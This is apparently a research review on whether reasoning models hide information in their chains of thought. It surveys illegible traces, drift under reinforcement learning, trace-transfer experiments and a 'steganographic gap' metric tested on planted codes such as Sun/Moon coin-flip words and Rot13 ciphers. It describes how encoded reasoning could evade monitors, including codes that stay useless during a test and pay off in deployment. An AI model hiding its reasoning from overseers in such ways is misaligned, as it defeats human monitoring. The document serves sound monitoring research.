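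The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 with Targon to 2.28 with Novita. With Targon, 20.3% of traces scored 7 or more, while none scored above 5 with Novita. R1 also gave more correct answers with Novita (40.5% instead of 36.6%) and fewer incorrect ones (28.8% instead of 40.3%). The rest were partially correct. The difference was largest on the questions with the least legible Targon traces. Where a question's three Targon traces averaged at least 7 for illegibility, 78% of answers were wrong with Targon and 48% with Novita. The most likely explanation is that Targon was running R1 badly, so much of the gibberish came from the hosting rather than from a habit of the model.

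Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose still thinks the models get some use out of illegible text, and that the results for the Qwen models probably depend less on the provider. The two also agree that the re-run shows illegible reasoning did worse than the readable reasoning R1 could have written, but doesn't compare illegible reasoning with stopping early.

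The scoring is another weak point. Jose had heard that the judge gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar limitations of using language models as judges, and reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models at all. The same researcher gave QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model, complete traces to answer from. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

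### Rival explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces: a better language, accidental by-products, a way to clear the context, deliberate obfuscation, random drift, and clashes between learned routines. All six can operate at once. Grouping them by what the odd text would be doing helps in judging whether something is hidden.

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the odd text | What else to expect |
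|---|---|---|
| Training residue | Little or none | Choice of words unrelated to intermediate results |
| Compression | Large | The same reasoning in fewer tokens |
| Private shorthand | Large, unless plain words with the same meaning replace it | Meanings that a reader can learn from context |
| Padding | Moderate, and other filler would work as well | Long blocks, especially when the model is stuck |
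| Hidden code | Large, even if text with the same apparent meaning replaces it | Choice of words that follows intermediate results |

**Training residue** arises because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including any stumble that happened to follow a good step. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and keeps wearing them. Meta reported a similar effect in one of its coding models, where gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded. Jose favours a version in which the odd words are "vestigially useful", perhaps because they trigger further passes through the model, and Schoen agreed. Jose expected deleting them to do a little harm.

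Drift could also produce odd wording without any such accident, because nothing in training keeps the language fixed. In that case, making a model write normally should not hurt its performance. DeepSeek found that performance fell slightly when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, so 1a3orn doubts that drift is the whole explanation.

DeepSeek-V3.2 writes increasingly clipped sentences as its traces go on, probably imitating the way people write hurried notes. Compression is also a natural guess, because many developers, including DeepSeek-V3.2's, penalise long traces, but the model's abbreviations often save no tokens. In puzzles about events named after animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", each of which takes two tokens where the full word takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 written out in full.

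**Private shorthand** fits "watchers" and "scoreboard" best. Schoen compares o3's traces from before safety training to notes a person jots down for their own use, which aren't meant to hide anything but would be hard for a stranger to follow.

**Padding** could explain some of the long repetitions. 1a3orn suggests that a model stuck in one line of thought might write filler until that line is far enough back in the text to lose its influence. GPT-5's traces contained many rows of dots, and a commenter noticed that nearly every row had exactly 16 dots. Rows of the same length can't store a number that changes with the problem, so if the dots help at all, they probably help as padding.

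Few people explain o3's style as a hidden code. 1a3orn includes deliberate obfuscation for completeness but sees no easy way for it to arise unless training acts on the content of the reasoning trace. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests that o3's style may have formed under this kind of adversarial pressure, but this is speculation about training that OpenAI has not explained.

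o3 used "marinade" more on dull science puzzles than in alignment tests, where it had more reason to expect scrutiny. This is evidence against a motive to hide, but not against encoding in general. A model might use a code just because it helps with hard problems, and the code should then appear in science puzzles.

A better test would swap odd passages between traces from different problems. If the passages are padding or residue, the model should do about as well with one of similar length from another problem. If they hold intermediate results, the swap should cause errors, and the errors should depend on which passage was swapped in. Deleting passages or counting words can't distinguish these two cases.

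### Is readable English the default?

Whatever explains o3's peculiar wording, Sullivan and Koller argue that training on final answers allows other models to develop something similar. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. They prove that imitation training puts a finite limit on drift, while reinforcement learning on correct answers doesn't. They also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach.

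The second theorem doesn't show that a model has to become unreadable to get better. Its measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and it becomes infinite if a model never gives a wrong answer that humans sometimes give. A model that wrote perfect English and was always right would therefore have infinite drift.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on school mathematics problems, each five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitating worked solutions. They cut each trace off at different points and had three other small models guess the original model's answer from the partial trace alone. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation, even when the versions compared had similar scores. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve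 many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering.

Sullivan and Koller also had the separate training runs read one another's traces. The Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than the runs trained by imitation, which suggests that each had drifted in its own direction. The imitation runs had all copied the same solutions, so some of their advantage is unsurprising. Such drift could make a model both easy to recognise and hard for others to read, even if it used no code.

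Schoen argued on LessWrong in 2026 that reinforcement learning on outcomes makes meanings drift unless developers take steps to prevent it. 1a3orn and nostalgebraist thought that readability depends on the details of training, and that o3 is the exception. They pointed out that Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and that some of these models are more capable than o3. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning of several frontier models and whether it was complete. They likewise found that the reasoning was easy to monitor.

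Schoen replied that outsiders don't know what pressure the developers of those models applied to the reasoning, which is a fair point. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* confirms that the graders used to train some recent OpenAI models could see the chain of thought, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several Claude models. But nostalgebraist objected that if readable traces always count as a sign of hidden pressure, no trace could be evidence against Schoen's view. Pressure also doesn't reliably make text more readable. Schoen reports that o3's long repetitions seem to come almost entirely from its later safety training, which included training on example traces, though the drifting meanings were already there before that training.

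Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less about hidden codes than they might seem to. Schoen doesn't claim that models invent a new language from nothing, and nostalgebraist accepts that o3's traces were hard to read even before the repetitions.

They also have to decide how many independent cases there are. An excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning that Sullivan and Koller reprint contains "illusions", a word o3 uses often. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI started GPT-5's reasoning training from o3's traces. This is plausible, because models trained on another model's output do pick up its habits. If so, the two models would count as one piece of evidence about what reinforcement learning does. The same applies to Claude, whose readable style may come partly from earlier Claude models.

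OpenAI's later models don't show a simple trend. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less non-standard language than GPT-5. According to the system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), though, evaluators at Apollo Research found that about 0.55% of that model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Words in these scripts were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into loops, but they often made sense as replacements for the English words, so a monitor that reads several languages could follow many of them.

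## Can other models use a model's reasoning?

Models can usually use another model's reasoning. A weaker model given a complete trace from a stronger one comes close to the stronger model's accuracy, even when different companies built them. Much of this gain comes from copying the answer, which a complete trace normally states. But other models also benefit from traces that stop before the answer, so they must be able to use at least some of the steps. Models from the same family may be slightly better at using each other's reasoning. Nothing so far suggests that this possible advantage comes from information in the text that models outside the family can't use, though few of the experiments could have detected such information.

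### One model writes, another answers

In the basic experiment, a *provider* model writes a reasoning trace for a question, and a *receiver* model answers the same question with the help of that trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used twelve pairs, made from three providers and four receivers. The providers were two versions of Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The receivers were weaker models, namely two smaller Qwen3 models, SmolLM3-3B, and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

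The researchers divided each trace into ten pieces of roughly equal length. They gave the receiver the first piece, then the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At each point they ran the receiver in two ways. In *force-answer* mode, they closed the reasoning section, so the receiver had to answer immediately. In *free-generation* mode, they left the section open, and the receiver continued the reasoning before answering, as if it had written the earlier part itself. The receiver made five attempts each time, and the researchers used its most common answer.

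The problems came from three benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on knowledge. ZebraLogic has puzzles in which a model uses clues to fill in a grid showing, for example, who lives in which house and which phone they own.

On their own, the providers solved 70% to 84% of the AIME problems and the receivers 16% to 46%. With complete traces, the receivers nearly matched the providers. The remaining gap, averaged over all pairs and both modes, was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Part of the ZebraLogic gap seems to come from answers in the wrong format. The smallest receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 8% of the ZebraLogic puzzles without traces, so the traces account for nearly all its success on that benchmark.

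### Copying the answer

These gaps are small partly because of *answer leakage*, where the trace states the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues recorded the piece of each trace in which this first happened. In force-answer mode on AIME, 94.5% of the receivers' first correct answers came at or after that point (counting only runs where the provider was right and the receiver was right at some stage). The receivers' accuracies also rose almost together, although the best receiver was nearly three times as accurate as the worst when working alone. Their accuracies would be expected to rise together if they were all repeating the same number once it appeared.

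A small gap between provider and receiver on complete traces can't rule out encoded reasoning, because the receiver may copy the stated answer without understanding the steps. For example, the invented model that records even or odd running totals in the style of its lists might end its trace with "so the sum is odd". Any receiver could then give the right answer without noticing the lists, and the gap would be zero even though the provider had relied on a code throughout.

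Leakage explains less on the other two benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the answer, but the receivers could already answer 41% to 63% of the questions on their own. On ZebraLogic, 40.1% came before the trace had stated the full solution. But by the time a receiver first got a puzzle right, the trace had stated 82.8% of the grid on average, and the receiver could probably fill in much of the rest by elimination.

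### Using the steps

Free generation provides better evidence that receivers use the reasoning itself. On AIME, 88.1% of receivers' first correct answers in this mode came before the answer appeared in the trace. On ZebraLogic, 77.1% came before the full solution appeared, and at that point the trace contained only 37.7% of the grid on average.

The AIME figure probably overstates how much the traces helped. It doesn't exclude problems that a receiver could solve without a trace, and a receiver that retries the same problem with each longer prefix has several chances to succeed by chance. There is also an error in the other direction, because Cheng and colleagues searched the AIME traces for the correct number. If the answer was 12, a 12 in an unrelated calculation would count as leakage. This would overstate copying in force-answer mode and understate independent success in free generation.

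They also looked at 494 AIME cases in which the receiver failed without a trace but succeeded with a partial trace that didn't yet contain the answer. A language model sorted these by what the trace had provided so far. In 235 cases it was mainly an approach to the problem, in 234 it was intermediate results, and the other 25 were mixed or unclear. These labels are rough, as the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B had only explained how to work out the losing positions in a token game, starting from small numbers of tokens, and R1's Llama student solved the problem from there.

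The ordinary meaning of the text therefore helps receivers answer. But a receiver also has the question, so it can redo any step that it can't read. A receiver that ignored the list styles in the even-or-odd example could add up the column again. Cheng and colleagues also never had a provider answer from its own unfinished trace, so their experiment would not have shown whether the provider might have got more out of the same prefix than the receivers did.

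### Does the author get more from its own trace?

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* They had five models answer questions using their own traces and each other's, after another model had deleted any sentences that stated the answer. In MedCalc-Bench, one of their two benchmarks, a model has to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 of these questions, using traces from the three strongest models.

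| Model answering | No trace | GPT-OSS-20B's trace | QwQ-32B's trace | DAPO-Qwen-32B's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45 | 43 (own) | 39 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B | 36 | 40 | 38 (own) | 40 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38 | 44 | 37 | 41 (own) |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18 | 44 | 37 | 40 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 10 | 26 | 34 | 31 |

Models had no clear advantage over other models when using their own traces. OpenThinker-7B did about as well with GPT-OSS-20B's traces as GPT-OSS-20B did, even though it scored only 18% without a trace. With 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be chance. A bigger limitation is that the three strongest models hardly needed their traces. GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with no trace than with its own, so it is unlikely to have stored much in the text that it needed later.

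Removing the stated answers affected Nemotron, the smallest model, the most. Its score with GPT-OSS-20B's traces fell from 39% to 26%. It had scored 10% with no trace, so nearly half of its improvement depended on seeing the answer. The other four models' scores on these traces changed by five points or less, and did not always fall.

Pal and colleagues also measured how often two models gave the same answer, right or wrong. Sharing a trace raised this rate from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66%, and agreement was higher when one of the two models had written the trace. Habit could explain this difference, because a model that tends to use a certain formula or way of rounding will probably do so in both its trace and its answer, making it less likely than another model to depart from the trace. The difference could also mean that a model gets something from its own trace that other models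 don't.

They also trained two small models on this task by reinforcement learning. Agreement among the five receivers of each model's traces rose from 11% to 39% for one model and from 25% to 46% for the other. This doesn't contradict Sullivan and Koller's result, which compared reinforcement learning with imitation, not with the same model before training. Reinforcement learning could make traces easier for other models to use, but not as easy as imitation would.

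### Reusability and verifiability

A receiving model can fail to benefit from a trace because of its own limitations, so it helps to test the same traces on many receivers. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models write traces for five benchmarks, then had ten models, most of them very small, answer the questions using those traces. *Verifiability* is the percentage of questions on which the receiver gives the same answer as the model that wrote the trace, whether or not that answer is correct.

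*Reusability* measures how often a trace changes the receiver's answer. It uses only questions that the provider gets right. If the receiver gets such a question wrong by itself, it sees the provider's trace, and the question counts as "helped" if its new answer is right. If the receiver was right by itself, it sees a version of the trace with errors added, and the question counts as "harmed" if its new answer is wrong. The score is then

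100 × (helped + harmed) / (questions the provider got right).

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4-reasoning scored 84 for reusability and 88 for verifiability. The 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 67 and 80, although it was more accurate (94% versus 81%). On average across the five benchmarks, models with more reusable traces tended to be less accurate. This is weak evidence, since it comes from ranking only four models.

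A high reusability score isn't necessarily good evidence of understanding either. A receiver that copied the conclusion of every trace it saw would contribute to a high score, because it would follow corrupted traces as readily as correct ones. In a revised version of the study, Aggarwal and colleagues split the score into its helpful and harmful parts and found that R1 often refused to corrupt its own reasoning and returned a correct trace instead. This may partly explain R1's low reusability score.

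The revised version also reports that, on GSM8K, the share of a receiver's errors that a correct trace repaired varied by 50 percentage points between the seven receivers, but by only six points between the four providers. So when a single receiver gets little out of a trace, the receiver is a more likely cause than anything hidden in the text.

Phi-4 resisted corrupted traces better than any other receiver, but corrupted traces from Phi-4-reasoning misled it completely. This could be a family effect, since Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning from Phi-4. But Phi-4-reasoning's corrupted traces were also the most misleading for receivers in general, so the relationship between the two models may not matter here.

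### The within-family advantage

*CoT-X* (2025) reports a family effect on a larger scale. The researchers tried four sizes of DeepSeek-R1 and four of Qwen3 in both roles, which gave 64 pairs, including each model with itself. They used 7,501 multiple-choice questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. The traces were often thousands of tokens long, so the researchers shortened them to between 64 and 1,024 tokens, either by keeping only the beginning or by having Qwen3-32B summarise them.

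Transfer was stronger within each family than across families. Across families, Qwen3 models did better with R1's traces than R1 models did with Qwen3's. The simplest explanation is that Qwen3 models are much better at these exams. Qwen3-8B scored over 40 points more than the 7B version of R1 when each worked alone, so it would probably do better with almost any trace.

To measure a family effect, one has to cancel out differences in ability. Suppose a Gemma model and a Llama model each start solutions, and another Gemma model and another Llama model each continue them. Let A_GL be the accuracy when Llama continues Gemma's solutions, and define the other three accuracies in the same way. Then

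within-family advantage = ½(A_GG + A_LL) − ½(A_GL + A_LG).

Each of the four models appears once in each half of this formula, so a model that is simply better raises both halves equally.

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this form on 5,000 mathematics problems. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B started the solutions, and Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B continued them. The researchers chose the cut-off points by log-probability instead of length, so surprising text counted for more than predictable text. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

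| Share handed over | Gemma to Gemma | Gemma to Llama | Llama to Gemma | Llama to Llama | Within-family advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 49.9% | 53.2% | 38.5% | 46.3% | 2.2 points |
| 75% | 55.3% | 63.8% | 42.0% | 50.1% | −0.2 points |

These numbers don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that family plays a decisive role in whether such a handover works. A two-point advantage on 5,000 problems is probably more than chance, but it is small and disappears when the provider hands over more of the solution. If the text held steps that only a model from the same family could read, the advantage would more likely grow as the text got longer. The best result in the experiment also came from a handover between families. Llama-3.1-8B solved 63.8% of the problems when it took over late from Gemma, compared with 47.8% by itself.

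### Familiar format or hidden information?

The two main explanations for a within-family advantage are that the text is in a familiar format, which makes it easier to continue, and that it holds information that models outside the family can't extract. Models in the same family may also have learned similar things, which would let them fill in steps that the reasoning leaves out.

The summaries in *CoT-X* seem to favour the familiar-format reading. Summarising a trace, rather than keeping only its beginning, helped most when the answering model was small or came from the other family. *CoT-X* attributes this to summaries putting the trace into a more neutral form. But the summaries also differed in content, because the summariser was set up to keep material close to the conclusion, while truncation usually cut the conclusion off. With a limit of 64 tokens, which left room for little besides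 the conclusion and key evidence in a summary, average accuracy was 52% with summaries and 37% with truncation. Much of that difference could be answer leakage. Qwen3-32B also gets about 80% of these questions right by itself, so it may have added some of its own medical knowledge to the summaries.

Under both readings, rewriting a trace should shrink the within-family advantage. If models from other families only had trouble with the format, their accuracy should rise, whereas if rewriting destroyed a code, the accuracy of models from the same family should fall. Distinguishing between them would require comparing rewritten traces with complete originals, with stated answers removed from both.

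Evidence from a wider range of models suggests that model family matters less than how much of the work a trace shows. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models and had weak models answer from progressively longer prefixes of each trace. They ranked the 12 models by the weak models' average accuracy on problems that all 12 had solved. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first, and GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate of the 12 on the benchmarks, ranked eleventh.

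This ranking changed little when the researchers excluded prefixes that already contained the answer (the average rank correlation was 0.84), or when they used receivers from a provider's own family. So the same traces tend to be useful to models inside and outside the provider's family. GPT-OSS-120B's traces are concise, probably because it skips steps that it can do within its layers but a weak model can't. If so, the missing information isn't in the text, even in hidden form. However, the ranking would also stay the same if every provider's traces were harder for outside models to use by the same amount, so it can't rule that out.

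Some models are also bad at continuing text they didn't write. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tests this in 15 open-weight models by inserting misleading or helpful steps into their reasoning. It finds that aggressive filtering of training data can make a model's ability to recover from misleading steps vary a lot between checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training). Since one model can vary this much, a two-point difference between model families could occur without encoded reasoning.

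"Family" is a loose category in these experiments too. DeepSeek made R1 models of the sizes used in *CoT-X* by training Qwen2.5 base models on R1's output, so the supposedly unrelated families both descend from Qwen. Of the five models that Pal and colleagues used, all but GPT-OSS-20B also come from Qwen. In four of the twelve pairs in *Reasoning that Travels*, a Qwen3 model reads a Qwen3 model's reasoning. If models with a common ancestor shared a code, some of the models treated as outsiders might be able to read it. GPT-OSS-20B's traces are more informative, because Qwen-based models used them well even though they don't share its lineage.

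Most pairs also have a weaker model use a stronger model's reasoning. This is useful for reusing reasoning that takes a lot of compute to produce, and it resembles a weak monitor reading a strong model's reasoning. But when the weaker model does worse, it may only be because it is less capable. A fair test needs a second model about as capable as the one that wrote the reasoning, which is also the idea behind the steganographic gap.

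Cheng and colleagues have published their code and outputs. Two of the models that provided traces are fairly well matched, with Qwen3-4B solving 70% of the AIME problems and GPT-OSS-20B solving 77%. One could give each model unfinished traces from both, keep only the problems that neither solves without a trace, and apply the within-family formula, treating each model as its own family. If the models did better with their own traces than their abilities predicted, the next step would be to rewrite the traces and see which model's accuracy changed.

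## How can information that only the author can use be measured?

One way to measure this information is to give the same text to its author and to a similar model, and compare how much it helps each. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this comparison into a score called the steganographic gap. The score mostly works as intended on codes they planted. But it can also be positive when there is no code, for example because the second model is weaker or is unfamiliar with the author's format. Nobody seems to have published a score for the ordinary reasoning of a deployed model.

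### The same text can help one reader and not another

Mutual information, used earlier to distinguish fingerprints from codes, doesn't depend on who is reading. Encrypting a text with a fixed cipher doesn't change how many bits it carries about the answer, because anyone with the key could recover the original text, but a monitor without the key may get nothing from it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore proposed measuring *usable information*, which counts only what a particular kind of reader can extract.

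Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z the text, and let V be the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any method in V can reach from the question alone, and H_V(Y | X, Z) is the lowest it can reach with the text as well. The usable information is the improvement:

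I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z).

Suppose two readers see text from the invented model that uses bulleted lists for even running totals and numbered lists for odd ones, and neither reader can add up the column without help. Before seeing the text, each gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 50%, which is a loss of one bit. The reader that can apply the list rule then gives the correct answer a probability of 100%, so its loss falls to zero. The text therefore holds one usable bit for that reader and none for the other.

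A reader can also fail because its methods are too simple. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives the example of a reader limited to linear predictors, which may get little from a signal that encodes the answer very non-linearly. Suppose a trace has two lists, each in one of two styles, and the sum is even if the styles match and odd if they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression, which gives each list its own weight and adds up the results, would assign each answer a probability of 50%. A reader that compared the two styles would be right every time.

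Processing a text can increase its usable information, but not its Shannon information. Decrypting the text does this, and writing out a skipped step probably does too. However, Xu and colleagues note that Shannon entropies add up in ways that theirs generally don't, so there may be no clean way to divide a trace's usable bits between its words and its formatting.

On average, a text can't make the best reader in V do worse, because V has to include methods that ignore the text, but it can on a single question. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a per-item version of the measure, which is negative when a model would have done better without the text. For example, a reader that had learned that bullets usually mean "even" would score below zero on a question where they don't.

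### From usable information to a gap

Anwar and colleagues replace the log loss with any score the tester cares about. Probabilities are hard to compare between language models, partly because they depend on style. For oversight, people also often care more about accuracy.

They then compare two readers. The *Receiver* is the model suspected of using hidden content. When the text is a reasoning trace, this model is also its author. The *Sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the code. The tester chooses an *auditing task*, which consists of a set of questions X with known answers Y and a scoring rule u. This can be the task the Receiver was working on when it wrote the text, or a different one, such as determining whether the text mentions a certain fact.

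For each reader, the best average score with the text is

U(Y | X, Z) = max E[u(Y, d(X, Z))],

where d is a way of turning the question and the text into an answer, and the maximum is over all those available to that reader. U(Y | X) is the best score from the question alone. The rest is subtraction and one division:

I_rec = U_rec(Y | X, Z) − U_rec(Y | X)

I_sen = U_sen(Y | X, Z) − U_sen(Y | X)

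steganographic gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = (I_rec − I_sen) / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

If the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. The normalised gap has no units and can't exceed 1 if neither gain is negative. When the gap is positive, the normalised gap is the share of the Receiver's benefit that the Sentinel doesn't get. It is meaningless if the text doesn't help the Receiver, so the test needs questions on which the model benefits from reasoning.

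Nobody can search through every possible d, so the researchers prompted the models and treated the resulting score as the best possible one. Both models got the same prompts, which told them to answer immediately. Otherwise a Sentinel could have worked out the answer itself and appeared to have understood the text. By default, the researchers sampled five traces per question and ten answers per trace. When a model did worse with the trace than without it, they counted its gain as zero, since it could have ignored the trace.

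The gap depends on the choice of task, even in the simple list example. If the trace states the final answer, both readers can copy it, so the gap is zero despite the code. Deleting the answer, or keeping it and asking for the running total after the first batch, would give a gap of 50 points and a normalised gap of 1.

### Code words for coin flips

In the clearest test, a model has to track a coin through up to eight flips, given whether each result matches the one before. This is the even-or-odd problem again, because the answer depends only on the number of changes. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a small Qwen model on this task. The first wrote "heads" and "tails" normally. The second lost reward for using those words, and its prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The third could write "Sun" or "East" for heads, and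 "Moon" or "West" for tails.

When the four-word model answered from its own traces, its accuracy was 52 percentage points higher than without them. The two-word model gained 37 points from the same traces. The gap is therefore 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, or 15 points, and the normalised gap is

1 − 0.37 / 0.52 = 0.29.

So the two-word model missed 29% of the benefit. With the plain-word model as the Sentinel, the normalised gap rose to 0.92, which means that model gained only about four points. When a model served as its own Sentinel, the gap was close to zero, as it should be.

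The plain-word model did better on the two-word model's traces, with a normalised gap of 0.70. The Sentinel had two unfamiliar words both here and in the 0.29 case, but the scores are very different. The two-word model already used two of the four words in the four-word code. If it could use only the traces that ended on one of those two words, and all four words were equally common, it would have missed about half of the benefit. It missed less, perhaps because it could infer "East" from the steps around it. As Anwar and colleagues conclude, counting unknown code words is a poor substitute for testing what a Sentinel can do.

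A person would notice "Sun" and "Moon" and could guess what they stood for. The gap measures only whether a Sentinel can use the text, so it covers openly encoded reasoning as well as the steganographic kind. The longer the researchers made two Sentinels think about the two-word model's traces, the smaller the gap became. The Sentinels may have been solving the puzzle themselves, although their prompt forbade it. But they also stated the code correctly more often, so at least part of the improvement was probably real decoding. The score of 0.92 is for a Sentinel that had to answer at once, and a monitor that could reason first might well do better.

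### When the Sentinel is weaker

To vary the amount of hidden text, Anwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write ordinary traces. They then enciphered a random share of the words with Rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The Receiver read the original and the Sentinel read the partly enciphered version. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so they first wrote the Sentinel's numbers out as words.

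They ran this with two different Sentinels, a second copy of the same model and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the results on GSM8K in percentage points. The Receiver gained between 58 and 59 points in every case.

| Share of words in cipher | Same-size Sentinel's gain | Gap | Smaller Sentinel's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
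| 50% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| All | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

With a matched Sentinel, the gap rises smoothly from about zero to the Receiver's full gain, but with the smaller Sentinel it starts far below zero because the smaller model gains more from a readable trace. Its accuracy rose from 15% without a trace to more than 90% with a readable one, while the Receiver's rose from 32% to more than 90%. The gap was still negative when the smaller model couldn't directly read a quarter of the words, so someone who used this Sentinel and looked only for a positive gap would have missed the cipher.

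A weak Sentinel can also cause the opposite mistake. Anwar and colleagues prove this with a simple example in which the signal is the right answer, 0 or 1, plus random noise. The Receiver guesses 1 if the signal is above one half and 0 otherwise, and is right 69% of the time. The Sentinel always guesses 1 and is right half the time. The gap is 19 points even though nothing is encoded.

Something like this may already happen with compact reasoning. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Capable yet Parsimonious* that strong models could make almost full use of short reasoning text obtained from GPT-6 Astra, while weaker models benefited less. The likely reason is that the text skips steps, as with GPT-OSS-120B's concise traces. If a weak model were the Sentinel, this difference would count towards the steganographic gap even if nothing was encoded. Testing Sentinels of different strengths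 helps, because a gap caused by weakness should close as the Sentinels improve. A gap that remains is better evidence of a code, though a strong enough Sentinel might eventually break a real code too.

### The answer depends on the question

A text can have a large gap on one task and almost none on another. Anwar and colleagues showed this by repeating the Rot13 experiment with the digits left in place. Although every word was in cipher, the gap in predicting the answer was under one point on GSM8K and 2.5 points on MMLU-Pro, because the Sentinel could still follow the numbers. In half of the traces, they had also inserted sentences saying that the model was being evaluated. The gap in detecting these sentences was 37 points on MMLU-Pro, and the Sentinel did no better than guessing.

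The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for the task, not on how much of it there is. A single hidden bit can produce the largest possible gap if it determines the answer. A hidden message about something else produces no gap, however long it is, so an arithmetic task would not reveal a watermark that identifies the developer.

Testing more tasks can reduce the range of hidden messages that go undetected, but no finite set of tasks is enough to detect them all. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any such set, there can be a hidden message that is irrelevant to every task in it and still gives its reader an advantage on some other task.

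They also prove that a code can be useless during a test and useful afterwards. Suppose a model's list style records whether the answer matches the result of a fair coin flip. Without the coin's result, the list style gives no information about the answer, even to the model that knows the rule, so the gap is zero. If the model later learns how the coin landed, it can recover the answer. In practice, the coin could be anything available in deployment but missing from the test, such as a file or a web page.

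### A code that anyone can read

A good measure shouldn't flag a code that everyone can read. To check this, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In their data, all English applicants were rejected and all Welsh applicants accepted, while applicants' finances predicted the right decision only 70% of the time. The training encouraged a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and penalised mentions of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, so its summaries conveyed something beyond the finances.

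The untrained base model could use this information equally well, since both models were right 88% of the time with the summary. The normalised gap was −1 because the summary raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and the base model's by about 22. This implies that the trained model was better at guessing without the summary. As with the smaller Qwen model, the difference in starting points made the score negative.

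When the researchers asked for the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, the summary didn't help either model. The trained model's tone varied with nationality, but the model couldn't infer nationality from the tone, at least with the prompts they tried. So a model can put information into a text without being able to recover it. Showing that a natural habit varies with some fact about the problem is therefore not enough. The model must also be able to infer that fact from the habit.

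The code might not have stayed public with more training. Anwar and colleagues report that in the earlier experiment by Farquhar and others that inspired this one, the model switched, after much more training, from a public code based on tone to a private one that a base model couldn't read as well.

### Two misleading gaps

Anwar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, and tested whether it and four Sentinels could recover a secret value from its traces. Once the model had learned the cipher, it generally had an advantage over all four Sentinels, and the normalised gap tended to grow with more training. The gap was smaller for Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5 (0.10 and 0.65 respectively after 5,000 training examples, for example).

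This could be evidence that a model's relatives can read its code, and Anwar and colleagues suggest that shared habits of processing text might explain it. But they also report that the GPT-5 Sentinels often returned empty replies to ciphered text, possibly because of their safety training, and an empty reply scores the same as a failure to read the text. The secrets were mostly numbers, which the cipher left unchanged, and this probably helped any Sentinel that did try. To show that being related to the model helps, one would have to count only attempts that got a real answer, or use an unrelated Sentinel that doesn't refuse.

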